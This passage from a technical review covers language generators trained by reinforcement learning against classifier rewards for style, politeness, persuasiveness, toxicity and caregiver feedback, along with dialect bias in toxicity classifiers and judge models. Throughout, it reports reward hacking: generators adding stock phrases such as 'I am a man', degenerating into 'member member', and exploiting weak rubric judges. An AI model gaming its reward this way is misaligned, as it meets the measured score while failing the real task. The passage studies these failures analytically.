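Shortcuts also appear in dialogue generation. In *Stylistic Dialogue Generation via Information-Guided Reinforcement Learning Strategy*, Su, Cai and colleagues (2020) trained Chinese chatbots to sound male or female. Their classifier, trained on replies that annotators had marked as very unlikely to come from the other sex, was 91.7% accurate. When Su and colleagues applied Niu and Bansal's method from the politeness work, the generator wrote a bland reply and added a phrase to the end. For the male style, the phrase was "I am a man". The female version answered a remark about getting up at five with "I have already got up, I like him, I like him."

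Human judges largely agreed with the classifier about style. They gave the male replies from this method 4.58 out of 5 for style, more than any other system got, but only 2.31 for quality. The reward measured only style, and the easiest way to earn it is to add a phrase that can follow any reply. Su and colleagues also blame the search, because there are so many possible replies that free sampling mostly reinforces frequent phrases that happen to score well.

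Their remedy restricts where the generator may experiment. It uses pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly a word x goes with a style s:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x;s)=\log\frac{p(x,s)}{p(x)\,p(s)}$$

A word's value for a style is zero if the word is as common in that style as it is overall. A word counts as stylistic if its value is at least three quarters of the highest value any word has for that style. During training, the generator starts from a human reply such as "My husband and his friends". It must keep the neutral words and can replace only "husband" and "his". It can write "My wife and her friends" to raise a male-style score, but it cannot add a stock phrase at the end. Once trained, it writes without these constraints.

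Five judges rated each reply for quality and style from 1 to 5, and ranked the systems, with 1 as the best rank.

| Training method | Quality | Style | Average rank | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.19 | 3.01 | 2.86 | 19.7% |
| Niu and Bansal's method | 2.32 | 4.11 | 2.47 | 13.2% |
| New words at random positions | 2.94 | 3.43 | 2.36 | 20.2% |
| New words at stylistic positions | 3.01 | 3.84 | 1.73 | 24.9% |

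Most of the recovered quality comes from staying close to a human reply, since choosing positions at random gives nearly the same quality. Choosing them by PMI mainly improves style. On a second dataset, with emotions instead of gender, this method scored 2.89 for quality and 3.99 for style, while Niu and Bansal's method scored 2.35 and 4.47.

The classifier stayed the same, so the old phrases would still score well. One sample from the improved system, "I am a woman who never gets up late", is relevant but still relies on the same kind of phrase. The method also needs a human reply to build on, and it would miss a style that depends more on sentence structure than on single words.

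### Dialect and toxicity labels

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, common among Black Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) estimated how likely each tweet in two widely used datasets was to be in this dialect. Tweets more likely to be in the dialect were more often labeled "offensive" in one dataset (r = 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (r = 0.35).

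They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the "offensive" labels was 91.4% accurate overall, and more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on tweets in white-aligned English (87.5%). Yet it flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive white-aligned ones. Its accuracy was still high because most of the dataset was labeled offensive, especially the tweets in African American English, and a classifier that flags nearly all of those tweets matches their labels most of the time. Breaking accuracy down by dialect therefore didn't show the problem, which was visible only in the false positive rates.

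Annotators are part of the cause. Sap and colleagues had people rate 1,351 tweets, and told some of them which dialect each tweet was probably in. Raters who weren't told said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for raters who were told. Three quarters of the raters who gave their race were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this literature, cites later work in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

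The covariance rule predicts that a generator rewarded for low toxicity scores will drift away from African American English, even where the content is harmless. Changing the classifier can help. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect hate speech while suppressing signs of dialect, which substantially cut false alarms on African American English with little loss of accuracy. But biased classifiers remain in use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular classifier, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average.

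### Larger classifiers and judge models

Large models still have the dialect problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 large models, including GPT-5, pairs of texts with the same content in standard and African American English. Eighteen models judged the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 judged those versions professional less often, by an average of 77 points. Using such a model to reward professional tone would strongly discourage a text generator from using the dialect. The experiment used only 35 constructed pairs, but models from nine organisations largely agreed. Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a small sample of a model's labels with human ones, is unlikely to reveal the bias.

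*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a larger bias when a model compares the two dialects directly. Naming the dialect increased this bias, whereas it had made Sap and colleagues' human raters more lenient. Preference classifiers are also affected. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that 17 public reward models matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on texts converted into African American English.

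Accidental noise affects newer judge models less. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation to texts that models were checking for social bias. At a realistic level of noise, a small Llama model from 2024 changed 12.3% of its verdicts, and two models from 2026 changed about 2%. Random typos are still a mild test, because reinforcement learning searches for any text that raises the score.

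In Huang and colleagues' tests, larger models were generally better at rejecting patterns chosen to fool them. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the fake answers, but a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12.0%. Checkers that output a verdict directly, as an ordinary classifier does, were much harder to fool than checkers that write out their reasoning first. One of the direct checkers served as the reward for a full training run with no sign of exploitation. This is encouraging for classifier rewards, although the generator easily exploited the Sudoku classifiers, which also gave direct verdicts.

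In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong judge during training. Each judge checked answers to medical questions against a list of criteria, and three stronger models reviewed its decisions. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the reviewers on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. Among the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, the share that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. For the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The judge that was more accurate before training was therefore also more reliable during it, though it still made errors.

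Even with the strong judge, the reviewers preferred the model from before reinforcement learning when they compared answers without the list. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate, concise and relevant. As with "I am a man", much of the decline in quality was in areas that the reward did not measure.

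## Politeness, persuasiveness and toxicity classifiers as rewards

Su and colleagues got "I am a man" from a training method that Niu and Bansal had developed for politeness. In the original politeness experiment, the method made replies more polite without any loss of quality that human raters could detect. The size of the side effects depends on the strength of the reward and the constraints on the generator, and both varied widely in experiments with politeness, persuasiveness and toxicity classifiers. Most of these experiments used GPT-2 or smaller models, so their numbers are out of date, but they measured the side effects in unusual detail.

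### Politeness in film dialogue

Niu and Bansal trained a politeness classifier on requests from Wikipedia editors. It labelled 85.0% of new Wikipedia requests correctly, but only 70.2% of requests from Stack Exchange. The version they used as a reward was trained on requests from both sites, but it scored film dialogue, which is even less like its training data. In a random sample of film lines, most scores were sensible, but "they were in a car accident" got 0.10 and "excuse me, does that flask belong to this man?" got 0.03.

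The generator, Polite-RL, learns from two losses at once:

$$L=L_{\text{imitation}}+w\,L_{\text{reward}}$$

The imitation loss falls as the generator gives more probability to the script's next line. The reward loss applies the policy gradient, with the politeness score as the reward. Niu and Bansal set the weight w to 2. The imitation loss has a similar effect to the KL penalty, because a generator that answered everything with "thanks" would predict film scripts badly.

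"Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data" compares Polite-RL, which uses a politeness classifier as a reward, with two systems that use the same classifier without reinforcement learning. The label-conditioned model is trained with a politeness label in front of each conversation, scaled by the classifier's score for the real reply. At test time, the label is set to 1 to request a polite reply. The fusion model averages the next-word probabilities of an ordinary dialogue model with those of a language model trained only on film lines that the classifier scored above 0.8. As a sanity check, the paper also tests a program that answers every line with one of ten stock sentences, such as "thanks." and "no problem."

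Two people rated replies in 300 conversations from 1 to 5.

| System | Classifier score | Politeness (human) | Quality (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogue model | 0.49 | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Fusion | 0.61 | 3.23 | 3.05 |
| Label-conditioned | 0.72 | 3.63 | 3.39 |
| Polite-RL | 0.61 | 3.50 | 3.54 |
| Ten stock sentences | 0.93 | 3.66 | 2.99 |

Polite-RL was significantly more polite than the ordinary model, but its small gain in quality was not statistically significant. The label-conditioned model did about as well on both measures, so in this experiment reinforcement learning had no clear advantage over labelling the training data. The label-conditioned model can also produce rude replies on request, whereas Polite-RL needs a separate training run for that. Fusion, which gave half the weight in each word choice to a language model that was not given the conversation, did worst of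 the three. Its quality fell significantly, and its gain in politeness could be due to chance.

Polite-RL reached a politeness score of 0.61, well below the 0.93 that a generator would score by producing only the ten stock sentences. Human raters would agree that such a generator was polite, so the classifier would be correct. The replies would still be poor, because the reward does not measure their quality. Su and colleagues' version of the method raised style much further than Polite-RL did and lost far more quality. The tasks and languages also differ, but how strongly each system was optimized for style probably explains much of the contrast.

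Niu and Bansal saw hints of the stock-phrase problem when they replaced the fixed baseline of 0.5 with the score of the generator's most likely reply and got worse responses. They speculate that this stricter comparison usually leads to a few very generic and very polite replies. In theory, a baseline does not change the average update, so if they are right, the effect must have come from noise in the updates.

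"Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data" does not count politeness markers before and after training, so the evidence on which ones became more common comes from a handful of samples, in which compliments stand out. When a character says "pretty song", the ordinary model answers "I know" and Polite-RL answers "you sound like a goddess". After a line describing how a man's lips twisted into a smile, Polite-RL says "your lips are so beautiful", which compliments the wrong person. The classifier reads the reply without the conversation, so a misdirected compliment gets as much reward as an apt one.

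Niu and Bansal also measured how much small changes in each word of a sampled reply affected the classifier's score. "Smart", "sir" and "sorry" had the largest effects. All three are markers of politeness, so using them more often is partly the intended result, but using "sir" for people who would not be addressed that way is a side effect.

### Persuasiveness and shorter arguments

In *Audience-Centric Natural Language Generation via Style Infusion*, Moorjani, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write persuasive arguments, then tested which linguistic features had changed. Their reward came from a preference classifier built on BERT, a pretrained model for reading text. Given two arguments for the same side of a question, the classifier predicts which one annotators found more convincing. It learned from 16,000 pairs on 16 topics and was 89% accurate, and 87% accurate on topics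 it had not trained on.

As in Polite-RL, the training loss mixes imitation with reward:

$$L=C\,L_{\text{reward}}+(1-C)\,L_{\text{imitation}},\qquad C=b\,(1-a)$$

The imitation loss trains GPT-2 to reproduce the human argument that annotators preferred. The reward loss is meant to raise the classifier's score for GPT-2's argument when the classifier compares it with that human one. The number a is the classifier's confidence that the preferred human argument is the better of its pair, and b is a cap that Moorjani and colleagues varied from 0.1 to 1. If the classifier is 90% confident and b is 0.5, C is 0.05, so GPT-2 learns from such a clear-cut pair almost entirely by imitation.

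Moorjani and colleagues also used the classifier to select additional training data. They searched about 300,000 news articles for sentences resembling the arguments and kept those that the classifier ranked above at least one similar sentence in the original collection. They also trained GPT-2 on this enlarged data without any reward, so the effect of the reward can be separated from that of the data.

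In a statistical model fitted to the human pairs to identify features of persuasive text, winning arguments tended to be shorter and easier to read, with fewer syllables per word. They also tended to contain more misspelled words, which few people would consider part of persuasiveness. The trained generators then wrote arguments on new topics, and t-tests compared each feature of these arguments with the same feature in the output of untrained GPT-2.

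| Feature | In winning human arguments | Enlarged data, no reward | Enlarged data and reward (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | shorter | shorter, p < 0.0001 | shorter, p < 0.0001 |
| Total dependencies | fewer | fewer, p < 0.05 | fewer, p < 0.0001 |
| Total dependency distance | smaller | smaller, p < 0.0001 | smaller, p < 0.0001 |
| Syllables per word | fewer | no significant change | no significant change |
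| Flesch readability score | higher | lower, p < 0.0001 | lower, p < 0.05 |
| Volume | larger | larger, p < 0.01 | larger, p < 0.0001 |

A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject, and its distance is how far apart the two words are. Volume estimates how much ground a text covers, based on the meanings of its words. The share of jargon did not change significantly either. Moorjani and colleagues suggest this is because they defined jargon as words outside the vocabulary, which GPT-2 could not produce.

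The first three rows of the table may all reflect a single change in length. Both dependency measures are totals over the whole text, so cutting an argument in half roughly halves them even if its sentence structure stays the same. Untrained GPT-2 also often repeated itself ("it's good for the economy, it's good for the environment"), so a generator's text would score as shorter and simpler if the generator just stopped repeating itself.

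Readability more plausibly contributes to persuasion, but it did not improve. The enlarged data made the text harder to read, and adding the reward only partly reversed this. At b = 1 the change in readability was no longer significant, though words had slightly more syllables (p < 0.05). At b = 0.8 the text was still clearly less readable than untrained GPT-2's. If the reward were reliably teaching plain writing, one would expect a steadier pattern. Volume did rise, and covering more material in less space is plausibly persuasive.

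Moorjani and colleagues report the significance of each change but not its size. They also combine all the features into one percentage of agreement with the human pattern, weighting each feature by how strongly it is associated with winning. Untrained GPT-2 scored 29.5%, training on the enlarged data raised this to 44.0%, and the best version with a reward reached 50.2%. About 70% of the total improvement therefore came without using a reward to train the generator.

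When the classifier reward had more weight, length became an obvious shortcut feature. In a separate test with fixed weights, the generator trained with 90% of the loss weight on the classifier's part wrote "Schools should teach physical education because it's a good thing." With 10%, it wrote about habits that last into later life and the benefits of teamwork. The 90% version showed some of the strongest feature changes, including shorter length, and Moorjani and colleagues call its arguments poor.

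The same experiment for memorability used 2,200 pairs of film quotes. Memorable quotes were short and used uncommon words. Agreement with the human pattern rose from 40.7% for untrained GPT-2 to 51.3% with enlarged data and 62.4% with the reward at b = 0.5. One output at that setting was "When solving problems, dig deeper than a grave." But at b = 0.8 agreement was 48.1%, lower than the 51.3% reached without the reward. With results this uneven, it is hard to attribute any one gain to the reward.

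The evaluation was also entirely automatic, so it is unknown whether people would find the trained generator's arguments more convincing. One of its better samples supports a complaint about plastic bottles with a precise figure for the oil used to make plastic. Such a figure can sound persuasive even if it is false, and the reward does not check its accuracy.

### Social norms from a children's comic

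*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a classifier of socially acceptable behaviour. Its first training labels came from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. Peng and colleagues adapted the classifier to science-fiction plot summaries and to a catalogue of plot points for fiction writers. It transferred poorly to a third collection, short stories about everyday life, so they gathered new labels for those stories.

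They first trained a small GPT-2 on each collection, then trained it again with the classifier's verdict. The loss for a generated sentence s simplifies to

$$L(s)=\ell(s)\,\big[1+k\,(1-C(s))\big]$$

where ℓ is the average word-prediction loss and C is 1 if the classifier accepts the sentence and 0 if it does not. The strength k shrinks as training goes on. A rejected sentence thus produces a larger loss, in proportion to the ordinary one. Peng and colleagues rely on the ordinary word loss to keep the text from breaking into incoherent fragments.

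Both the classifier and paid raters judged sentences from before and after this training.

| Collection | Unacceptable, by classifier | Unacceptable, by people | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 64% → 26% | 58% → 23% | 81.1 → 83.0 |
| Plot points | 81% → 59% | 73% → 53% | 34.3 → 32.3 |
| Science fiction | 35% → 16% | 27% → 18% | 23.9 → 24.5 |

On the first two collections, the classifier's and the raters' figures improved by similar amounts. On science fiction, the classifier's figure fell by 55% and the raters' by only 31%, so a good part of the apparent gain was not real. The science fiction comparison deserves the most weight because it uses 300 sentences, while the other two use 50 each.

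Before they were used as rewards, the classifiers were already 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate on GPT-2's sentences than on human sentences from the same collections. Peng and colleagues thought the drop was probably inconsequential, but it was a warning sign because reinforcement learning would change the sentences further.

Perplexity barely changed, perhaps partly because Peng and colleagues updated only one of the model's 12 attention heads. They did so because the collections were small and GPT-2 easily overfitted them. But perplexity does not measure how training changes the stories. Fiction needs villains, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that many plots need heroes who do violent things for good ends. A generator that avoids describing such acts can earn a high reward but may write worse stories.

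### Toxicity scores and variety

Lu, Welleck and colleagues, in *Quark* (2022), returned to the idea behind Niu and Bansal's label-conditioned model and turned it into reinforcement learning. Their method, also called Quark, repeats three steps:

1. The generator writes continuations of many prompts, and a classifier scores them.
2. The program sorts all continuations collected so far by score, cuts the list into five equal groups and puts a label for its group in front of each text.
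3. The generator trains on the labelled texts with the ordinary language-modelling loss, plus a KL penalty.

The generator always samples new texts with the label of the best group, so the groups improve from round to round. Niu and Bansal, by contrast, labelled a fixed set of film lines once. Because the groups depend only on rank, how much higher one text scores than the next makes no difference.

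The reward came from Google's Perspective API, a commercial service that scores how toxic a comment is, and the generator was a large version of GPT-2. Each system generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless-looking test prompts. The table gives the toxicity of the worst continuation, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The perplexity figures were computed with a larger GPT-2.

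| System | Worst toxicity | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |

DAPT and GeDi involve no reinforcement learning. DAPT continues GPT-2's ordinary training on non-toxic text, and GeDi uses a second, smaller language model to adjust each word choice, much as Niu and Bansal's fusion model does. Both produced slightly more varied text than the two reinforcement learning methods, but they removed far less toxicity, and the larger GPT-2 assigned their text much lower probability.

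Perspective provided both the reward and the automatic toxicity scores, so the human comparisons matter as a separate check. Raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. They found it more fluent in 26% and less fluent in 19%. In most cases they had no preference, which is unsurprising because the prompts looked harmless. Quark did reduce toxicity, with no sign of a loss in fluency.

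A small change to the method produced a large side effect. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best fifth of the texts, the share of prompts with a toxic output fell from 3.5% to 1.4% on their validation prompts, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and distinct-2 fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the generator overfitted to the few texts in the top group. This version would have seemed the best if judged only by toxicity.

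By comparison, removing the KL penalty raised perplexity only from 12.7 to 13.3 and left distinct-2 at 0.79. Training on all five groups seems to be the main reason the generator's language stayed intact, since it was still trained on ordinary and even toxic text under the other labels.

### Rare toxic outputs and "member member"

Quark's 3.5% is the share of prompts with any toxic text among 25 attempts, so a single toxic text is much rarer than that. Reinforcement learning struggles to go lower, because it directly reduces the probability of a bad text only when the generator happens to sample it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. A second language model learns to write what the generator would write if low scores were good:

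$$\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda\,r(x,y)\big)$$

This is the formula for the ideal generator, with the sign of the reward flipped and the current generator in place of the reference model. Each training step combines an ordinary policy-gradient update with an update that lowers the probability of the second model's texts.

Zhao and colleagues used a toxicity classifier as the reward only in a toy experiment, in which DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2, continued "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The outputs were short enough for them to calculate the total probability of a list of swear words exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Ordinary methods reduced that probability quickly and then stalled. Their method, RePULSe, reduced it much further with nearly the same average reward.

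Judged only by reward and swear words, the run was a complete success, but near the end of training the generator's typical continuations were "member member" and "contributor contributor". Zhao and colleagues attributed the repetition to a quirk of the toxicity classifier, combined with the lack of anything to preserve fluency. The reward was the classifier's raw score for "not toxic", which, like log odds, has no upper limit.

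Zhao and colleagues used a strong KL penalty, with a coefficient of 10, to bring back sensible phrases such as "good man", "world leader" and "college professor". They report that coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty.

More realistic tests of RePULSe used preference classifiers and models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. RePULSe again gave a better trade-off between average reward (minus the KL penalty) and the share of very low-scoring replies. However, it needs about twice the computation per update, and ordinary methods with twice as many updates did better when the KL penalty was weaker and training stopped well short of convergence.

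Zhao and colleagues did not report separate scores for fluency or variety in these tests, but all four printed replies from the smaller model to harmful requests open with stock praise. Asked how to steal a friend's car, the model begins "What a fascinating question!" and then starts to explain that it is an AI without personal experiences. The paper prints no samples from before training for comparison, so the model may have already opened replies this way before it was trained with the reward.

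### Dialects and identity terms

A generator can also lose the ability to handle some people's language, which the fluency and variety scores above would not detect. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 for this loss after applying four methods, none of which is reinforcement learning: DAPT, GeDi, PPLM and filtering. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations while it writes. Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a toxicity classifier scores as least toxic.

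They then measured the altered models' perplexity on human-written tweets, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". For African American English, they compared harmless tweets in the dialect with equivalents in white-aligned English. Unaltered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the dialect, and this ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased GeDi's strength. Perplexity probably rose partly because the methods learned from online comments while the test used tweets, but that does not explain why the gap between dialects widened.

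Crowdworkers also compared the altered models' continuations with GPT-2's, for 50 prompts in each dialect. The altered models did worse on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African American English. The biggest drop was in staying on topic, where workers preferred the GeDi model's continuation half as often for prompts in African American English as for the other prompts.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that basic interventions worked well by the automatic toxicity measure, but made the models worse at covering both texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects.

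Filtering is the method closest to reinforcement learning, because it is the same as picking the best of N replies, with N = 10 and a toxicity classifier as the reward. A covariance rule holds there too. Xu and colleagues also argue that biased labels cause the problem, not any particular technique, since these very different methods all showed it. Lu and colleagues likewise warn that their own Quark models inherit the biases of the Perspective API.

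Suppose a toxicity classifier scores every text in a dialect 0.09 lower than its standard equivalent, about the average gap that Törnberg found in judge models. Under the ideal-generator formula with β = 0.05, training divides the odds of the dialect by about 6 (e^1.8), so a dialect that made up 10% of the outputs would shrink to 1.8%. Real training may stop well short of that, and a direct measurement on a generator trained by reinforcement learning would be better evidence than this calculation.

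The usual fluency score would not detect such a loss, and might even improve. Lu and colleagues measured how probable Quark's own text was under a larger GPT-2. Since GPT-2 already assigns lower probability to African American English, a generator that stopped writing it would probably look more fluent by this measure. Xu and colleagues instead measured how probable human text was under the altered model, and only this measure would reveal the loss.

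Welbl and colleagues found that after strong interventions to reduce toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts that still scored as highly toxic. This can happen even if the classifier's error rates stay the same, because toxic texts become rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. If a fifth of the outputs are toxic, about 18% of the flagged texts are false alarms, but if only 1% are toxic, about 85% of the flagged texts are false alarms. Further training then mostly suppresses harmless texts. If the classifier learned from labels like those Sap and colleagues studied, a disproportionate share of these texts would be in African American English.

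## Rewards learned from how caregivers answer children

Politeness and toxicity labels come from people whom researchers asked to judge a text, whereas caregivers react to what small children say unprompted. Fourtassi (2026), in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, gives the example of a child who says "need some milk". The caregiver answers "hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk". If caregivers say "hm?" more often after ungrammatical sentences, a classifier can learn from that difference.

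Caregivers seldom correct children's grammar explicitly, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether vaguer replies help children learn it. Researchers can't test this by raising children without such replies, but they can train a small language model on the speech that children hear and then train it further with a response classifier, which predicts from a sentence alone how a caregiver would reply. Because there are several kinds of reply, researchers can repeat the same training on the same generator with different rewards. This makes it easier to trace a side effect to its reward than in the politeness and persuasion experiments, where the generators and training methods also differed.

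### Clarification requests

*Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2023) found that caregivers' replies carry information about whether a child's sentence is grammatical. In a large collection of transcribed conversations, caregivers were more likely to ask for clarification after an ungrammatical sentence and more likely to acknowledge a grammatical one. Children's next sentences after clarification requests also tended to be more grammatical.

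In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) trained language models on speech addressed to children. They trained some of the models further by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for sentences that were less likely to prompt a clarification request such as "what?". The models trained with this reward produced more grammatical sentences than those trained on speech alone.

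A small difference in how caregivers respond to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences could be enough to make a generator more grammatical. Suppose a reward model gives every grammatical sentence 0.95, meaning a 5% chance that the caregiver says "what?", and every ungrammatical one 0.92. At β = 0.1, the formula for the ideal generator multiplies the odds of a grammatical sentence by 1.35 (e^0.3), so a generator that was grammatical 70% of the time would reach 76%. But if caregivers also say "what?" more often after unusual words or unexpected topics, the generator will drift towards common words and expected topics as well.

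Nikolaus and Fourtassi found that the gain did not carry over to standard grammar tests. These tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs in the park are jumping" and "the dog in the park are jumping". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP is a widely used collection of such pairs, and Zorro is a version limited to words found in conversations with children. Nikolaus and Fourtassi also showed that other types of feedback could in principle raise scores on this kind of test.

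### One generator, five kinds of reply

Liu and colleagues extended the experiment to five kinds of reply. Their generator is a very small model similar to GPT-2, with two layers and a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words. They trained it on the caregivers' speech, but not the children's, from CHILDES, a public archive of conversations with children. They trained versions on 100,000, 1 million and 10 million words, each with three random seeds, and used three more seeds for the reinforcement learning and three for sampling.

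Every reward model started from the same small DeBERTa, a pretrained model for reading text, and differed only in its labels. Software produced all the labels.

| Reward | Reply that earns a high score | How software labelled the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | anything except "huh?" or "what?" | classifier trained on hand-labelled replies |
| Acknowledgment | "okay", "yeah" or a partial repetition | keywords and a measure of repetition |
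| Structural alignment | reuses the child's sentence structure | shared pairs of neighbouring parts of speech |
| Semantic contingency | stays close to the child's meaning | similarity of sentence embeddings |
| Affective feedback | sounds warm, approving or supportive | emotion classifier |

Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

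Structural alignment is the number of pairs of adjacent parts of speech that a child's sentence and the caregiver's reply share, divided by the number of pairs in whichever sentence has more. "He is a turtle" contains the pairs pronoun–verb, verb–article and article–noun. The reply "it is a tortoise" contains the same three, so the score is 1. This is a narrow measure of structure. Liu and colleagues illustrate alignment with a child who says "I eat" and a caregiver who answers "Mommy eats too", but that exchange would score zero because "I" is a pronoun and "Mommy" is a noun.

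For comparison, another generator was trained with a reward model that had learned to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the datasets behind BLiMP and Zorro. Its results show roughly what the set-up can achieve when the reward targets grammar directly.

Training used PPO for up to 6,000 steps with batches of 1,024 sentences. The generator continued the first one or two words of real caregiver sentences. A sentence shorter than three tokens, or still unfinished after 20, got a reward of −1. The KL penalty adapted during training to keep the drift near a fixed target, so a reward with a larger scale should not have pushed the generator much further than the others. Two small terms added to the loss encouraged varied word choices and ordinary language modelling. Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest average reward, which favours versions that exploited the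 reward most fully.

### Which rewards improved grammar

Liu and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 sentences from each run and scored their grammaticality with a classifier from *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations* (Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The classifier was trained on more than 4,000 hand-labelled utterances and agrees with human annotators about as well as they agree with each other. However, it was designed to judge sentences within a conversation, and the generator's sentences had no surrounding conversation. A second measure, based on a model that corrects grammatical errors, showed largely the same trends.

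The table gives the estimated change in the probability that a sentence is grammatical, compared with the same generator before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Clarification request | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgment | +0.017 (not significant) | +0.017 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
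| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

With 100,000 words of initial training, the results were too noisy to compare, and the generators often produced strings that are not words. For the four rewards with significant effects, the changes were smaller at 10 million words than at 1 million. Rewards may change the generators' grammar less after more initial training, but two training sizes are too few to establish a trend.

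Liu and colleagues say that structural alignment succeeds because caregivers, who speak grammatically, are more likely to reuse the structure of a child's sentence if it was well formed. Rewarding reuse then indirectly rewards good grammar.

A simpler possible explanation is that the reward model learned how common a sentence's structure is, and common structures are mostly grammatical. This could happen because a caregiver's reply will often share part-of-speech pairs with the child's sentence by chance, especially if the child used a very common pattern like "that is a duck". To tell the two explanations apart, one could train a new reward model on children's sentences paired with replies from different conversations. If the new model improved grammar just as much, the benefit would come from how caregivers talk in general rather than from how they respond to a particular child.

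Sentence length alone probably doesn't explain the estimated loss under affective feedback, unless its effect is very different from the effect specified in the statistical model behind the table. This reward made sentences longer, and Liu and colleagues point out that longer sentences offer more chances for errors, but the model already controls for sentence length and for non-words.

### How the sentences changed

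Liu and colleagues show a few sentences from each generator trained on 10 million words. Before reinforcement learning, the sentences are varied and sometimes strange, such as "have you not any other little boys?" and "he is the name of the little girl."

Many of the samples generated after training for structural alignment follow one pattern, as in "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "so that is a duck". One of the errors, "we are a good boy", follows it too. It has the same parts of speech in the same order as "you are a good boy", so the two would get the same alignment score with any given reply. This reward therefore doesn't penalize the mismatch between "we" and "boy".

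The affective reward produced sentences like "i will put it over here if i put it in there" and "because your teeth i am watching this picture aren't they?" By the covariance rule, the increase in length suggests that the reward model scored longer sentences higher, perhaps because caregivers respond warmly to a child's more ambitious attempts. Liu and colleagues suggest that such feedback could encourage children to vocalise for longer, which may help them learn the sounds of the language. For text generation, the result mainly shows that rewarding the warmth of a caregiver's reply can lead to longer, more rambling text. The printed samples show no sign that the text itself is warmer.

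With semantic contingency, the generator used more content words (words such as nouns and main verbs, which carry most of the meaning) and a more varied vocabulary than with the other kinds of feedback. Most of its grammatical samples name something, such as "yes that is a doggie", "well it is a boat" and "there is an elephant". A caregiver can easily stay on topic after a child mentions an elephant, but has little to respond to after "put it in it".

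The samples for clarification requests are short and vague, such as "i don't know", "can you see it?" and "can't you?" Nobody needs to ask "what?" after "i don't know" in any conversation. The reward does not seem to have made the sentences clearer in a useful sense, since the errors include "there doesn't" and "see you shouldn't?" Several samples are close to the three-token minimum, so without that rule they might have become even shorter, like Pang and colleagues' two-token summaries. This is only a guess from a handful of examples.

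The direct grammar reward produced the least varied vocabulary. Sentences like "there is a horse", "that is a girl" and "that is a chair" are all correct, and a generator can produce thousands of them without risking an error. Liu and colleagues argue that some narrowing should be expected if a learner is abandoning ungrammatical options. That is reasonable for a model of a child, but a reward meant to correct grammar still changed the subject matter of the generated text.

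### "He a lion"

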